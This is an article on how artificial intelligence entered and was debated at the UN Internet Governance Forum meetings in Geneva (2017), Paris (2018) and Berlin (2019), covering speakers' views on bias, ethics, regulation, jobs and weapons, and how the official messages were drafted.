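# Artificial intelligence at the UN Internet Governance Forum, 2017–2021

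## The forum and the arrival of AI on its agenda in Geneva, 2017

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly meeting on internet policy, convened by the UN Secretary-General and open to anyone. Officials, company staff, campaigners and engineers take part as equals, an arrangement UN documents call "multistakeholder". They pass no resolutions and sign no treaties. Digital Asia Hub's *Findings from our AI Workshops* says of the forum that "there is no negotiated outcome". Artificial intelligence became one of the forum's leading subjects at its twelfth meeting, in Geneva on 18–21 December 2017.

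The forum began as a compromise. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference whose second half took place in Tunis in November 2005, many governments objected that the United States alone supervised the internet's system of names and addresses. They could not agree on a replacement, so in their closing text, the Tunis Agenda, they asked the Secretary-General to convene a forum for discussion, with no oversight powers and no binding results. The forum first met in Athens in 2006 and ran on temporary mandates for two decades. The General Assembly renewed it for ten years in 2015, so the organisers in Geneva could count on it only until 2025. In December 2025 the General Assembly finished a twenty-year review of the summit's results and made the IGF a permanent UN forum, which still takes no binding decisions.

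### How AI got onto the programme

The Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which sets the themes of each meeting and chooses workshops from participants' proposals. Governments and international organisations apply separately to run open forums about their own work. Main sessions are plenaries for the whole forum. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Summary of IGF 2017*, the MAG first met for the Geneva forum in early March, closed the call for workshops on 3 May and met again in mid-June to work on the programme. The final programme had 99 workshops, 45 open forums and eight main or special sessions. More than 2,000 people came. About 45 percent were from civil society and about 20 percent from governments, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *Final Report from the 12th Internet Governance Forum* (2018).

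AI reached the forum's agenda through workshop proposals. Proposers labelled their workshops with tags, some of which they invented, and the organisers built the programme around the most popular ones. The Just Net Coalition, a network of civil society groups, chose "Artificial Intelligence", "Social Justice" and "Regulation" for the proposal published as the Internet Governance Forum's *Making artificial intelligence (AI) work for equity and social justice* (2017). Cybersecurity was the most popular tag. The Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection), AI and "fake news" also came up often, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Chair's Summary* (2017).

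The Internet Governance Forum's timetable, *IGF Day 0* (2017), lists AI in a sub-theme called "New Technologies & Emerging Issues", together with the Internet of Things, big data, blockchain, virtual reality and fake news. This sub-theme had the most sessions, but that slightly overstates AI's prominence because the count included sessions on subjects such as digital currency and disinformation. At least nine of the more than 200 sessions that week had AI in their titles, and none of the nine was a main session. None of that year's Best Practice Forums, the working groups that gather experience on a subject between meetings, dealt with AI, though a later one did.

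In the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (2017), the captioned transcript of a workshop on the opening day, a participant recalled running a session on AI at the 2015 forum in Brazil, with about 150 people in the room. He said that the politicians he had approached took no interest, that nobody knew of any school that taught the subject, and that his group had asked exactly the questions on the Geneva slides. Asked what had changed in two years, he could name only a greater sense of urgency. A Brazilian researcher thought he was too gloomy about governments. The researcher agreed that no government would have considered the matter in 2015, but said that the White House and the British House of Lords had both taken it up by 2017.

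The list of hosts in Geneva supports the researcher's account. The Japanese communications ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, ran a workshop together. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, held an open forum, which its staff wrote up in the Internet Governance Forum's *Exploring implications of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2017). AI had come up at the IGF for some years, but in 2017 it was the subject of more sessions, backed by more influential institutions.

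### Fairness, bias and power in the workshops

The Just Net Coalition's workshop, held on 20 December with four partner organisations, went furthest on fairness. Its moderator, Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, asked participants to treat AI as a social force rather than a set of techniques. In the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Equity and Social Justice* (2017), he argues that once companies can draw intelligence from data and use it to run transport or health care, whoever holds the data gains a say over how everyone else lives. He said basic income mattered, but he wanted such systems to be designed justly from the start, rather than established first and the losers compensated afterwards.

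Norbert Bollow, the coalition's co-convener, doubted that anyone could build it in. He said that a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, needs a precise goal. A social network can tell it to maximise advertising profit but not social good, "because you can't put that into a number". A participant answered that people measure justice all the time, for instance by the gap between rich and poor. Malavika Jayaram of the Digital Asia Hub added that a Princeton class that tried to define fairness had come up with 21 definitions. The participant was right that justice can be given a number, but did not address who chooses which number to use. Bollow ended on that question, citing the human right to take part in public affairs and arguing that the choice of what an algorithm should aim at had become a public affair.

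Singh said regulators could write social targets into the systems that run hospitals and transport, and require AI systems to record in human language how they reached each decision, so that others could audit them. Regulators could also prevent any one company from holding all the data, even though three transport companies might run less efficiently than one that had all of it. Preetam Maloor, a strategist at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) who had once worked as an AI engineer, thought the talk of black boxes was overdone. He said that deep learning is hard to inspect, but that engineers can print out and read what some other kinds of program have learned.

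Speakers also disagreed about who was pushing the technology. "Innovation trumps everything", said Mishi Choudhary of India's Software Freedom Law Centre, a remark central to Saez's (2017) press report, *Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Societies, But What Cost To Social Justice?* A woman in the audience objected that big companies told this story to escape regulation, and that developing countries did not tell it. Choudhary replied that governments had adopted it too, and that India had built a biometric database and was ready to export it. Privacy had become an inconvenience, she said, and "the price may be democracy".

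A similar disagreement had arisen two days earlier at the workshop on inclusion. Its organisers, from research centres in Rio de Janeiro and New Delhi, reported on a three-day symposium that had brought some 170 people from more than 40 countries to Rio in November. Chinmayi Arun, of the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, hoped that researchers from the Global South, who had arrived too late to influence the design of the internet, could influence that of AI early. Singh, in the audience this time, objected that the research questions he had heard did not mention regulation, and predicted that people would have about as much say in designing AI as they had had in designing Facebook and Google.

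Speakers for governments and companies mostly favoured non-binding guidance. Masahiko Tominaga, Japan's vice-minister for policy coordination at the communications ministry, presented nine draft principles for AI developers, including transparency, controllability and safety, and stressed that they were non-binding. Karine Perset of the OECD described a possible non-binding, high-level framework that governments could use as a checklist. Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft asked for principles that engineers could put into practice, and cited a forecast that AI could double yearly economic growth in some rich countries by 2035. *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (Saez, 2018) and the workshop's transcript, *AI* (Internet Governance Forum, 2017), record these positions.

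Almost everyone mentioned algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse or unfair results from a computer system for some groups of people, but they did not all mean the same fault. Choudhary worried that only a few kinds of people make the data sets, which therefore hardly reflect differences in skin colour, gender and culture. A panellist in another workshop described a face-recognition system on HP computers that worked badly for people with dark skin, a problem that more varied data would help to fix.

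Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, described a fault that more data would not fix. She had looked at word embeddings, which represent a word by numbers learned from the text around it. Embeddings trained on text from the web associated women with the home and men with careers, as people do in psychological tests. The gender that the software associated with each occupation also had a correlation of about 90 percent with American employment statistics, so it had learned the inequality of the labour market quite accurately. Jayaram asked the equity workshop whether AI should reflect the world as it is or give people something better. Kyung-Sin Park of Open Net Korea suggested that the accuracy could be useful, because investigators could run such tools "backwards" to find discrimination that people practise without noticing.

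### Weapons, control and the future of humanity

The Geneva Internet Platform, which follows digital policy and reported on the sessions daily, judged that AI "dominated" the week's discussion of the digital future. It listed autonomous weapons and "the limits of AI's growth and its impact on the future of humanity" among the topics. Both subjects appear in the workshop transcripts but receive little discussion.

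Weapons came up mainly in asides. Maloor told the equity workshop that a UN group of experts under an Indian ambassador was meeting on a related issue, in what he called "a whole separate process". The captioners missed the name, but he almost certainly meant the talks on lethal autonomous weapons that had opened in Geneva that November. That separate process largely explains why weapons got little attention at the IGF, since diplomats already had another place to discuss them. Ping Lang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, worried about what would follow if terrorists or armed forces used AI and thought that states should strictly forbid it in some fields, but nobody in the exchange took the idea further.

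Loss of control appeared in Tominaga's speech as one risk of AI, next to lack of transparency. Bryson, speaking later on the same panel, dismissed the grander version of the fear. General intelligence, she said, is "a complete myth". Her argument ran as follows:

- Intelligence means doing the right thing at the right time, and finding the right thing is a matter of search.
- The possibilities multiply too fast for any search to cover them. There are more possible chess games of 35 moves than atoms in the universe.
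- Computation is a physical process that takes time, space and energy, so no clever algorithm can get round the problem.
- People and machines do well only by reusing searches that others have already made.

This shows that no machine will know everything, but not that no machine will outdo people. Chess is a poor example for the second claim, because a program had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov twenty years earlier without searching every possible game. Perset had just told the same audience that Kasparov liked to call himself the first knowledge worker to lose his job to AI.

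The longest exchange on the subject took place in a workshop subtitled "An East-West Dialogue". Bytedance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, organised it with the University of Zurich and a Chinese government research academy, and reported to the Internet Governance Forum that about 60 people came. In the Forum's transcript, *Social Responsibility and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an American journalist said that every new technology sets off a moral panic. He had written one of the first booklets on internet safety, but many of the dangers he predicted never came, and he had not predicted Russian interference in elections. He then asked about "the kind of thing Elon Musk is talking about".

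The panel took up the phrase "moral panic" more readily than the question about Musk. Ping Lang traced the panic to films in which machines seize power, and to the program AlphaGo's victory over a champion at the board game Go, which had left people in China wondering what remained for them to do. She could not say whether the films would come true. Irakli Beridze, of the UN's crime and justice research institute, talked about computer security. He had heard that attackers wrote 300,000 pieces of malicious code a day, and he expected machine learning to multiply them. Danit Gal, a researcher based in Beijing, conceded that AlphaZero frightened people by inventing chess moves nobody had thought of. She called such systems very rare, and said that people misunderstood the present technology and underestimated what it might become. A retired Swiss delegate warned from the floor that if human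 beings handed their decisions to AI and robots, it would be the end of "the specials" (presumably a captioning error for "the species").

None of these speakers described how a capable system might escape control or how to prevent it. A member of the audience in the inclusion workshop gave the more typical view. He said he had once been stuck in "the machines are coming" thinking but had come to fear that AI would empower a very small number of people. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Challenges for AI Development* (2017), a speaker raised a practical form of the control problem by asking whether the AI itself, the company providing the service or the programmer should be responsible when a system that keeps changing does something nobody intended.

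### Jobs, and the first official messages

Very little of this reached the forum's official conclusions, because these covered the high-level and main sessions but not the workshops. Geneva was the first IGF to publish messages, which are short, non-binding summaries of the discussions. The Swiss government, as host, prepared them with the IGF secretariat, the chair of the MAG and the organisers of the main sessions. They wrote one set for each high-level or main session, eight in all. No main session was about AI, so the subject could appear in the Geneva Messages only if it came up in a debate about something else. It appears in three of the eight sets.

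The fullest passage comes from the session on digital transformation and work. The International Chamber of Commerce had run a workshop on the future of work at the 2016 meeting in Mexico, and business participants left wanting a main session on technology and employment. According to the messages, some speakers expected societies to adapt as they had in earlier industrial revolutions, with some jobs disappearing and new services and markets creating others. Others foresaw deep changes in occupations, gaps in social protection and abuses of workers' rights. The proposed remedies included digital inclusion, active labour market policies (help with finding work and retraining), social safety nets and laws on company conduct. Participants generally supported education, and some speakers wanted schools to teach pupils to challenge new technologies as well as use them.

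The messages omit how little anyone knew about automation's effect on jobs, which speakers at the East-West workshop discussed more frankly. Beridze mentioned a new estimate that automation could take 800 million jobs by 2030, but said that nobody could predict the speed, just as nobody had predicted that a bitcoin would reach $19,000. He had found almost no discussion of the matter in his dealings with governments in developing countries. He doubted both of the proposed responses, a universal basic income and retraining, because the income would be hard to sustain and retraining on that scale would mean rethinking education from the bottom up. Ping Lang had heard a prediction that people would lose 80 percent of present jobs within two decades, but she was optimistic because every earlier technology had brought new work and people would always want services and entertainment.

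Her argument rests on precedent, but Beridze gave a reason to doubt it on the same panel, saying that earlier machines had replaced muscle while AI was challenging the mind. Views of the threat also varied by region. A Brazilian at the equity workshop feared that unskilled workers in poor countries would lose their jobs first. Jayaram reported that in parts of Asia with low birth rates and tight immigration rules, people saw AI as a way to make up for a shortage of workers.

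The other two mentions are brief. In the IGF's first main session on gender, participants warned that opaque algorithms and machine learning could make gender-biased decisions, and called for joint action to prevent this. The national and regional initiatives (NRIs), independent forums modelled on the IGF, held a session on digital rights. Participants expected AI and the Internet of Things to both help and harm human rights, and suggested standards and principles on privacy, security, ethics and accountability.

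Nearly every sentence in the messages attributes its view to unnamed people, with phrases such as "some argued", "others warned", "many noted" and "there was broad support". The drafters write this way because the forum lacks power. Nobody negotiates the text or votes on it, so they cannot claim that the meeting agreed, and they need nobody's consent to report both sides. The messages therefore record disagreements that diplomats would have negotiated out of the text. However, readers cannot tell whether "some" were two people or two hundred, or whether the optimists about jobs were employers and the pessimists trade unionists.

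The Geneva Internet Platform welcomed the messages as a step towards tangible results and found many points of convergence in them. A year later in Paris, there were calls for the forum to produce concrete proposals. By then, editors preparing the Internet Governance Forum's abridged report in 2018 had removed some of the hedges. For example, they changed a sentence saying that e-commerce "was seen as" an enabler of global trade to say that it "is" one. They kept the words "some" and "others" in the passages on AI and jobs.

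## The Paris meeting of 2018: ethics, human rights and who should set the rules

At the Paris meeting of 12–14 November 2018, AI had a place in a main session for the first time since it became a leading subject in Geneva. The MAG had asked the public which issues the forum should take up, and it sorted the answers into eight themes, each with a main session. One theme was emerging technologies, the forum's label for AI, the Internet of Things, blockchain, 5G and similar technologies. It had 15 of the 171 sessions, against 28 for cybersecurity, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Chair's Summary & IGF Messages* (2019). AI also came up outside this theme. The Internet Governance Forum's list of transcripts includes 11 sessions with AI in their titles, on subjects from children's rights to diplomacy, and two more whose titles mention algorithms.

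### The main session on emerging technologies

About 200 people came to the session on the morning of 12 November. The organisers had set three questions:

- How can transparency and accountability be assured?
- How should policy take account of ethics, and can anyone build ethics into a technology?
- How should the governance of new technologies be approached?

The panel had five members. David Redl ran the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the US government's agency for internet policy. Layla El Asri was a research manager at Microsoft. Satish Babu, a programmer from India, chaired a body representing Asian and Pacific internet users at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. Maarten Botterman, from the Netherlands, sat on ICANN's board and chaired an IGF group on the Internet of Things. Lorena Jaume-Palasí had founded the Ethical Tech Society, a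 campaign group in Berlin. The captioned transcript of the panel is the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018* (2018).

Jaume-Palasí wanted people to ask first who needs transparency and what for. She said that publishing a program's code would interest developers but would hardly help civil society. The public needs an explanation of what a system does and what its risks are, and then a way to hold the people behind it accountable. El Asri's description of machine learning gave another reason to doubt that publishing code is enough. A model picks up statistical relationships from data, and even its builders cannot tell how it gets from the data they put in to an answer. She wanted models that people can interpret and that report their own uncertainty, so that someone using a model in health care, for example, knows when to overrule it. She admitted that existing models were bad at this.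 Babu added that data would probably matter more than code in the long run, and that neither the public nor governments could check it.

Nobody on the panel thought that publishing code would be enough. In a separate short talk under the same theme, Etalab, the French government's open-data team, made the case for openness by presenting its policy of publishing the algorithms that public bodies use.

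The panel split more sharply over the second question. Jaume-Palasí said that nobody can write ethics into code. An algorithm generalises from data, and its formulas contain its makers' own idea of what is fair or optimal. She saw ethics as judging whether a rule fits a particular situation, as a court does, and said machines cannot take in the context. Mathematicians, data scientists, marketing managers and the officials who decide where to use a system shape it alongside coders, and she thought they should all answer for their choices. She therefore wanted engineers and marketers to have professional ethics like those of doctors and lawyers.

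El Asri agreed that this was hard but gave a counterexample. Most people accept that algorithms should treat groups equally, and in speech recognition, researchers can state this as a condition that the probability of an error should be the same for every gender, age group and accent. Babu mentioned the Moral Machine, an online test from MIT that collects people's answers to ethical dilemmas, and a project by the engineers' association IEEE to bring ethics into design. Vladimir Radunović of DiploFoundation, one of the two moderators, doubted that companies would follow El Asri's rule, because they would probably tune their software first to the accents of large groups of paying customers.

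El Asri showed that engineers can build in a standard of fairness once somebody has chosen it. But somebody still has to decide which groups to compare and which errors matter, the same problem that had come up in Geneva.

### Law, choice and whose ethics

Redl thought that much of what people called ethics was already law. When Jaume-Palasí said that marketers lacked a code of ethics, he replied that American law forbids unfair and deceptive marketing. He also doubted that one code could suit everyone. He said that a lawyer may lend a client money to keep a lawsuit going in Washington, but would be disbarred for doing so in New York. Jaume-Palasí answered that he was describing law. She did not want ethics to replace law, but said that law judges what people do, regardless of what they think, while ethics consists of values that a society shares before and alongside its laws and can use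 to judge a law unjust.

She did not want special laws for algorithms either. The Basel agreements already regulate how banks calculate risk without mentioning algorithms, and rules written for one technology soon go out of date. But she saw a gap in privacy and consumer law, which protect individuals, whereas AI sorts people into groups. She suggested thinking of Google and Facebook as infrastructure, which would lead regulators to ask, for example, who would keep their services running if the companies disappeared.

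Redl said the American approach was to let companies move fast and break things, but "if you break it, you bought it". Regulators and prosecutors would step in after harm occurred. Botterman contrasted this with European law, which sets principles in advance, and expected the two approaches to converge. He argued that ethics could guide innovation without stifling it, and blamed industry for Europe's new data protection law because companies had ignored privacy technologies that existed in the 1990s.

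Consumer law offers weak protection to people who never bought anything. Renata Aquino Ribeiro said from the floor that artists met every year to design makeup that fools face-recognition systems, because such systems were being used against human rights defenders. Those defenders are not customers of the firms that make the software. Redl apologised for knowing nothing about makeup, then explained why the United States took a hands-off approach to new technology.

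He also argued that adopting a technology is a personal decision. His father would never allow self-driving equipment in his 1967 Camaro, while Redl himself let an Amazon Echo control some of his lights and thermostats. Several people disagreed. A man from the Internet Society in Chennai pointed out that nobody can call an Uber without a mobile phone. Olga Cavalli, the other moderator, had been unable to visit sights in Spain because visitors had to book online days ahead. A South African participant said that banking without the internet had become practically impossible and that everyone was being forced in the same direction. Redl's examples were household goods that people can refuse, but his critics were talking about services that other people had moved online, which anyone who refuses the technology can no longer use.

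A Russian speaker asked whose norms developers would follow, since professions, religions and communities have different norms and, the speaker said, there is no "Ethics for Dummies". Botterman had already conceded that anyone building for the whole world faces many sets of values. He thought fairness and privacy were the closest to being generally accepted.

Maricela Muñoz of Costa Rica raised autonomous weapons, complaining that states had failed to limit them while the technology advanced quickly. A Canadian official called the military side more complicated, and no panellist pursued the subject. Botterman briefly wondered what would happen if AI learned to become more intelligent than people. He mentioned a former Google executive's view that such a system would learn from human behaviour, so people should set a good example. Radunović compared this to bringing up children.

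### How a proposal became an "agreement"

The Swiss hosts had led the drafting of the messages in Geneva, but in Paris the forum's secretariat drew them from the session reports, working with the organisers, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 key messages*. The reporting template reproduced in the Internet Governance Forum's *Emerging Technologies* required a synthesis by 2 November, ten days before the meeting opened. In an email on a list run by AlterMundi, a group that builds community networks, the organiser of another session told speakers that the secretariat wanted three messages in advance, and called this "quite a curious request".

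The first official message on emerging technologies shows this effect. It repeats, almost word for word, the organisers' advance description of the main session, including the call for "well-informed, sound, and sustainable policies", so part of what the forum published as the outcome of the discussion was written before the discussion took place.

The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 Messages* (2018) reports "agreement in the room" on an approach based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The organisers' account, the Forum's *IGF 2018 Emerging Technologies* (2018), presents the idea more tentatively. Under recommendations, the organisers ask whether the Declaration's principles might work better than trying to enshrine ethics in technology, because they depend less on national culture and have broader support. They later record a global approach based on human rights as a proposal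 in "feedback from the audience".

The transcript contains no such agreement. No speaker proposed the Declaration, the moderators never asked participants for their opinion, and the rapporteur left human rights out of his closing summary. Someone may have proposed the Declaration in writing, since participants could type comments on their phones for display on a screen. The captioners recorded only speech, and Radunović read out only two of the comments, neither about human rights.

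The secretariat was summarising a whole theme, so the agreement could have come from another session. Some speakers were certainly sympathetic to the idea. Digital Watch's *Who is in charge* reports that a speaker at a session on accountability for algorithms wanted to work out how existing UN human rights principles could guide the regulation of AI. Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence for human rights and SDGs* (2018) reports that the head of the free-expression group Article 19, at a session on AI and development, recommended UNESCO's principles of rights, openness, accessibility and multistakeholder participation. Neither account mentions an agreement on the Declaration. The official sentence also shares the phrase "globally accepted values and standards" with the main session's report, so that report is its likely source. Most probably, somebody turned a suggestion from the audience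 into an agreement while editing.

That changes the substance, though perhaps less than it seems to, since few people in Paris would have spoken against human rights. More importantly, the messages leave out the argument behind the suggestion. Its supporters offered human rights as an alternative to ethics, whereas the messages recommend both.

The organisers also recorded the case for a hands-off approach to regulating AI, on the grounds that consumer protection can safeguard people who have bought services. The official messages omit this argument. Hostility to the American position probably does not explain the omission, because the messages include two of Redl's other arguments without naming him: that poor connectivity will hold new technologies back, and that limits on anonymised data harm AI and society. But the omission hides a division over the session's third question, and the theme's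 other sessions do not justify it. The rapporteur of another session noted in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 Reports* (2018) that one questioner wanted governments and the UN to do more about AI and that other speakers disagreed. Silvia Grundmann of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, called for a regulatory framework. Kyung-Sin Park of Open Net Korea told a workshop that AI needed no law of its own, apart from measures to make companies share their data.

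The messages also softened the dispute over free choice. The South African speaker had complained of being forced to adopt new technologies. The messages say that some people will prefer old technologies, but that all societies will adopt the new ones in the long run.

### The other messages on AI

The Geneva drafters attributed opinions to "some" and "others", but the Paris drafters mostly left out attribution, so one panellist's opinion reads like the forum's. For example, they stated as fact that "Ethics cannot be enshrined in software code", which was Jaume-Palasí's position, although El Asri and Babu had offered counterexamples. El Asri's rule appears a few lines earlier, in a demand that speech recognition work equally well for different languages, ages and genders.

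The drafters also followed Jaume-Palasí in saying that some ethical rules become law, but that ethics covers much more of life and cannot replace law. They held that people make the decisions in new technologies and should answer for them, as Redl and the South African participant had argued. They wanted an inclusive mechanism for dealing with AI's problems but did not describe one. Their example of transparency was making algorithms more public, which Jaume-Palasí had thought of little use to civil society.

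The message on data is the most questionable. Redl argued that a machine is only as good as its data, so limits on anonymised data lead to narrow and biased results. That is true when some groups are missing from the data, but neither the argument nor the message addresses Joanna Bryson's point in Geneva that machines can learn inequality from data that reflects it accurately.

The drafters wrote that AI could help moderate content by checking news articles quickly and removing disinformation before it spreads. But they added that people themselves disagree about what hate speech is, and that the label could be used to silence an opposition. President Emmanuel Macron said in his speech to the forum that AI could recognise a terrorist video but could not yet identify irony or parody.

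The messages for at least five of the eight themes mention AI by name, up from three in Geneva. The cybersecurity messages include a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and those on gender warn of biased algorithms. The messages on emerging technologies, like the Geneva Messages, do not mention autonomous weapons or AI that exceeds human intelligence.

French groups produced a separate text, also called the Paris Messages, a name the official messages do not carry. More than a hundred volunteer students worked on it with the registry for French domain names, the government's digital advisory council, a think tank and the French chapter of the Internet Society. A working draft, the Internet Governance Forum's *Paris Messages for the IGF 2018* (2018), is considerably bolder on AI than the official messages. It says the use of AI should be "limited, supervised, human-centered and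 sometimes banned" in the most sensitive areas, and gives diplomacy as an example. It describes a chance to regulate the technologies while they are still young and praises the French privacy regulator's work on transparency and accountability, but it also warns that too much regulation could stifle innovation. Strong wording such as "banned" was easier to include because the text spoke for only a few national groups and did not have to reflect everyone's views.

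### Guterres, Macron and a climate panel for AI

António Guterres was the first UN Secretary-General to attend the forum in person. In *Secretary-General's address to the Internet Governance Forum*, he told participants that being multistakeholder was no longer enough and that they should also draw on many disciplines. He asked them to look beyond the "usual suspects" when discussing data and AI, perhaps by inviting philosophers to consider ethics, as well as anthropologists and others who rarely come to technology meetings. He opposed leaving the digital future to market forces, but thought that classical regulation did not fit many of the new problems.

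Macron was much keener on regulation than Redl, who spoke at the same meeting on the same day. Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, described a Californian internet run by powerful, unelected companies and a Chinese one controlled by the state. He wanted a third kind, which democratic governments would regulate together with companies and civil society. He also told the forum to start producing concrete proposals.

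Macron promised an equivalent for AI of the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. He had agreed on the project with Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and meant to lead it during France's 2019 presidency of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. Scientists, innovators and civil society would take part, with support from the OECD on innovation and from UNESCO on ethics. An IPCC for AI would have a harder job than the IPCC in one respect, because Macron wanted it to consider ethics as well as science, and the panel in Paris had just shown how little agreement there was on ethics.

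The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the European Union founded in June 2020. It combined with the OECD's AI programme in 2024. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a body closer to Macron's model, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026, are to assess the evidence in yearly reports without prescribing policy.

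### Who was talking about AI

The Geneva Internet Platform's *Final Report from the 13th Internet Governance Forum* (2018) analysed 135 session transcripts using software with a dictionary of digital policy terms. AI ranked first among the dominant issues, and digital rights, jurisdiction and cybersecurity were also prominent. This method measures how much people use certain words, and AI is easy to mention in passing. Judging by the session descriptions, internet access had the most sessions, and AI ranked behind access, content policy and a category for trust and ethics. Both results fit the Paris programme, in which AI had few sessions of its own but came up in many others.

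The Geneva Internet Platform also noted that the Global South was absent from international policy debates on AI, and called this a new gap. The main session was a mild example, since Babu was the only panellist from a developing country and used his opening remarks to discuss blockchain loans for fishermen. Governments made up 16 percent of participants, down from about 20 percent in Geneva, while the private sector's share rose from about 15 percent to 20 percent.

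Speakers from poorer countries discussed AI in Paris, mostly in smaller sessions. At a workshop on emerging economies, Nnenna Nwakanma of the World Wide Web Foundation feared that AI would fail in Africa because of the continent's many languages. Bikash Gurung, a developer from Nepal, said his country had to live with biased algorithms that reflected developed countries' outlook. Liu Chuang, from China, reported a shortage of university teachers and learning materials even there.

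Accounts of this workshop differ on what it concluded. In the Internet Governance Forum's summary, participants agreed that an ethical approach and inclusive design could govern AI. Digital Watch's *Emerging technologies* (2018) apparently covers the same discussion, with the same four speakers, but lists it as a session of the national and regional initiatives. It includes common global principles for AI among the conclusions and records Gurung's request for an international legal framework that Nepal's government could put into practice. The forum's summary omits his request, and the official messages contain no such framework.

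Loyce Kyogabirwe, who works for an African internet policy group, wrote about the session on AI and development for APC, an international network of civil society organisations. Participants heard an estimate that AI could add $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030. She wrote that many doubted the growth would be inclusive, because more than half the world's people were still offline.

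## The Berlin meeting of 2019: AI as a question of data governance

For the Berlin meeting of 25–29 November 2019, the MAG replaced the eight themes of Paris with three: data governance; digital inclusion; and security, safety, stability and resilience. It drew them from responses to a public call for issues and hoped to reduce duplication between sessions. Emerging technologies no longer had their own theme. The Internet Governance Forum's *Messages from IGF 2019* (2019) lists AI as one of 17 issues under data governance, alongside privacy, digital identity and "surveillance capitalism". Data governance had 31 of the meeting's 200 sessions.

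Classing AI under data made sense because most AI systems of the time learned from data. It led people to ask where the data came from, whom they described and who held them, which drew attention to privacy, discrimination and the power of the few companies with the largest collections. The theme was less useful for discussing dangers that do not come from the data, such as weapons that choose their own targets and job losses from automation. These dangers remain even if developers collect the data lawfully and protect people's privacy.

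AI had ranked first in the Geneva Internet Platform's count of the issues discussed in Paris. In Berlin it ranked sixth, although it had slightly more sessions than before, according to Digital Watch's *IGF 2019 Final Report* (2019). Ethics and trust ranked first and data governance second, and the counting software probably included much of the discussion of AI under those headings.

### The main session on human rights and ethics

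About 170 people attended the main session on AI on the morning of 27 November. The organisers asked what makes AI trustworthy and responsible, especially in its use of data; what part human rights law and ethical frameworks should play; and who should put such frameworks into practice, and how. Their plan and report, *Applying human rights and ethics in responsible data governance and AI* (Internet Governance Forum, 2019), describes the suggestion made in Paris that human rights might guide AI better than ethics as "one conclusion" of that meeting.

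On the first question, the moderator asked the panellists for definitions the length of a long tweet. Peggy Hicks, a director at the UN Human Rights Office, wanted AI "that my grandmother understands" and that she would not worry about anyone using on her children. Yoichi Iida, of Japan's communications ministry, described systems that follow the principles OECD and G20 governments had agreed. Mina Hanna of the IEEE began by discussing irresponsible AI. He objected to people treating software as a person and then blaming it for harm, which he called "moral outsourcing". He said the responsibility lies with those who design the tool and choose the data.

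They disagreed more over whether existing rules were enough. In the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, published under the same title, Hicks said that human rights law is largely sufficient and rests on 70 years of experience with rights such as privacy. She said nobody could know where the gaps were because nobody had done the hard work of applying that law to AI. She recommended starting with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what states and companies should each do.

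Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft also saw no need for a new framework. She pointed out that 42 countries had adopted the OECD's AI principles in May and that the G20 had followed in June. She thought people's time would be better spent sharing their experience of applying those principles. Iida said that governments had begun these talks to get the most benefit from AI, not to regulate its development.

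Digital Watch's *Applying human rights and ethics in responsible data governance and artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that Hicks and Nguyen saw no need for further frameworks or regulation. That misrepresents Hicks. She complained that the many ethical principles had not yet made a difference in practice, said "that's why we're talking about regulation", and later asked for more action at every level, from individual companies to the UN. Someone who thinks the list of human rights is complete can still want new laws to enforce it.

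Augusto Zampini Davies, a theologian at the Vatican, called human rights necessary but wanted a few more principles, because AI had already begun to influence how people vote. He feared a division between "data owners and data slaves", and asked who would pay for the transition when companies gained from AI but employed fewer people. Maricela Muñoz of Costa Rica again raised autonomous weapons, as she had in Paris. She agreed with Hicks that states and companies often ignored existing law, but asked whether weapons that select whom to kill without human control exposed a gap in the law, as the International Committee of the Red Cross believed. No panellist answered her question about weapons. Hicks's advice to apply the law first and look for gaps afterwards is risky for such weapons, since the gap might become obvious only after one had killed people.

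A participant in Munich wrote in to criticise the voluntary approach. The participant said that the EU's guidelines on ethical AI contained no red lines, and that 23 of the 52 experts who wrote them came from industry while only four were specialists in ethics.

### Proposals for transparency and accountability

Lisa Dyer said that members of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, charities and universities, were working on labels for the data behind a model, similar to the nutrition labels on food. The labels would let developers check whether the data suited their purpose or would perpetuate a bias.

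An example from Nguyen suggests the limits of such labels. Researchers used hospital records to work out which pneumonia patients needed urgent treatment, and the results suggested that people with asthma could wait. A doctor on the team saw that this made no medical sense. Hospitals had given asthmatic patients special care, so the records made their condition look less dangerous than it was. A label could have described the records accurately without revealing this problem, which took medical knowledge to notice.

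Hicks wanted companies to assess the effects of their systems on human rights before using them. She worried that careful companies would fall behind careless ones, and asked governments to change the incentives so that care became a commercial advantage. She also favoured national offices to advise on AI, especially its use by governments, with international support for countries that lacked the expertise. Hanna suggested regulatory "sandboxes", limited trials to test rules before applying them widely.

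Sarah Kiden, a doctoral student at the University of Dundee, recalled that a researcher at MIT had found that commercial face-recognition software classified Michelle Obama as a man. IBM and Microsoft repeated the tests and fixed the fault. Kiden was encouraged that companies were willing to listen.

The organisers had hoped for a roadmap from principles to practice, but they reported that their third question could serve as a starting point for one. Their recommendations largely followed Hicks in calling for full compliance with existing UN instruments before deciding whether the world needs more.

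A former coffee machine called IQ'whalo gave the closing statement. DiploFoundation had connected it to a GPT language model trained on the forum's earlier debates about AI. It told the audience, "We have to do it right when we talk about AI", and began its speech again when the moderator thanked it.

### The case for legal responsibility

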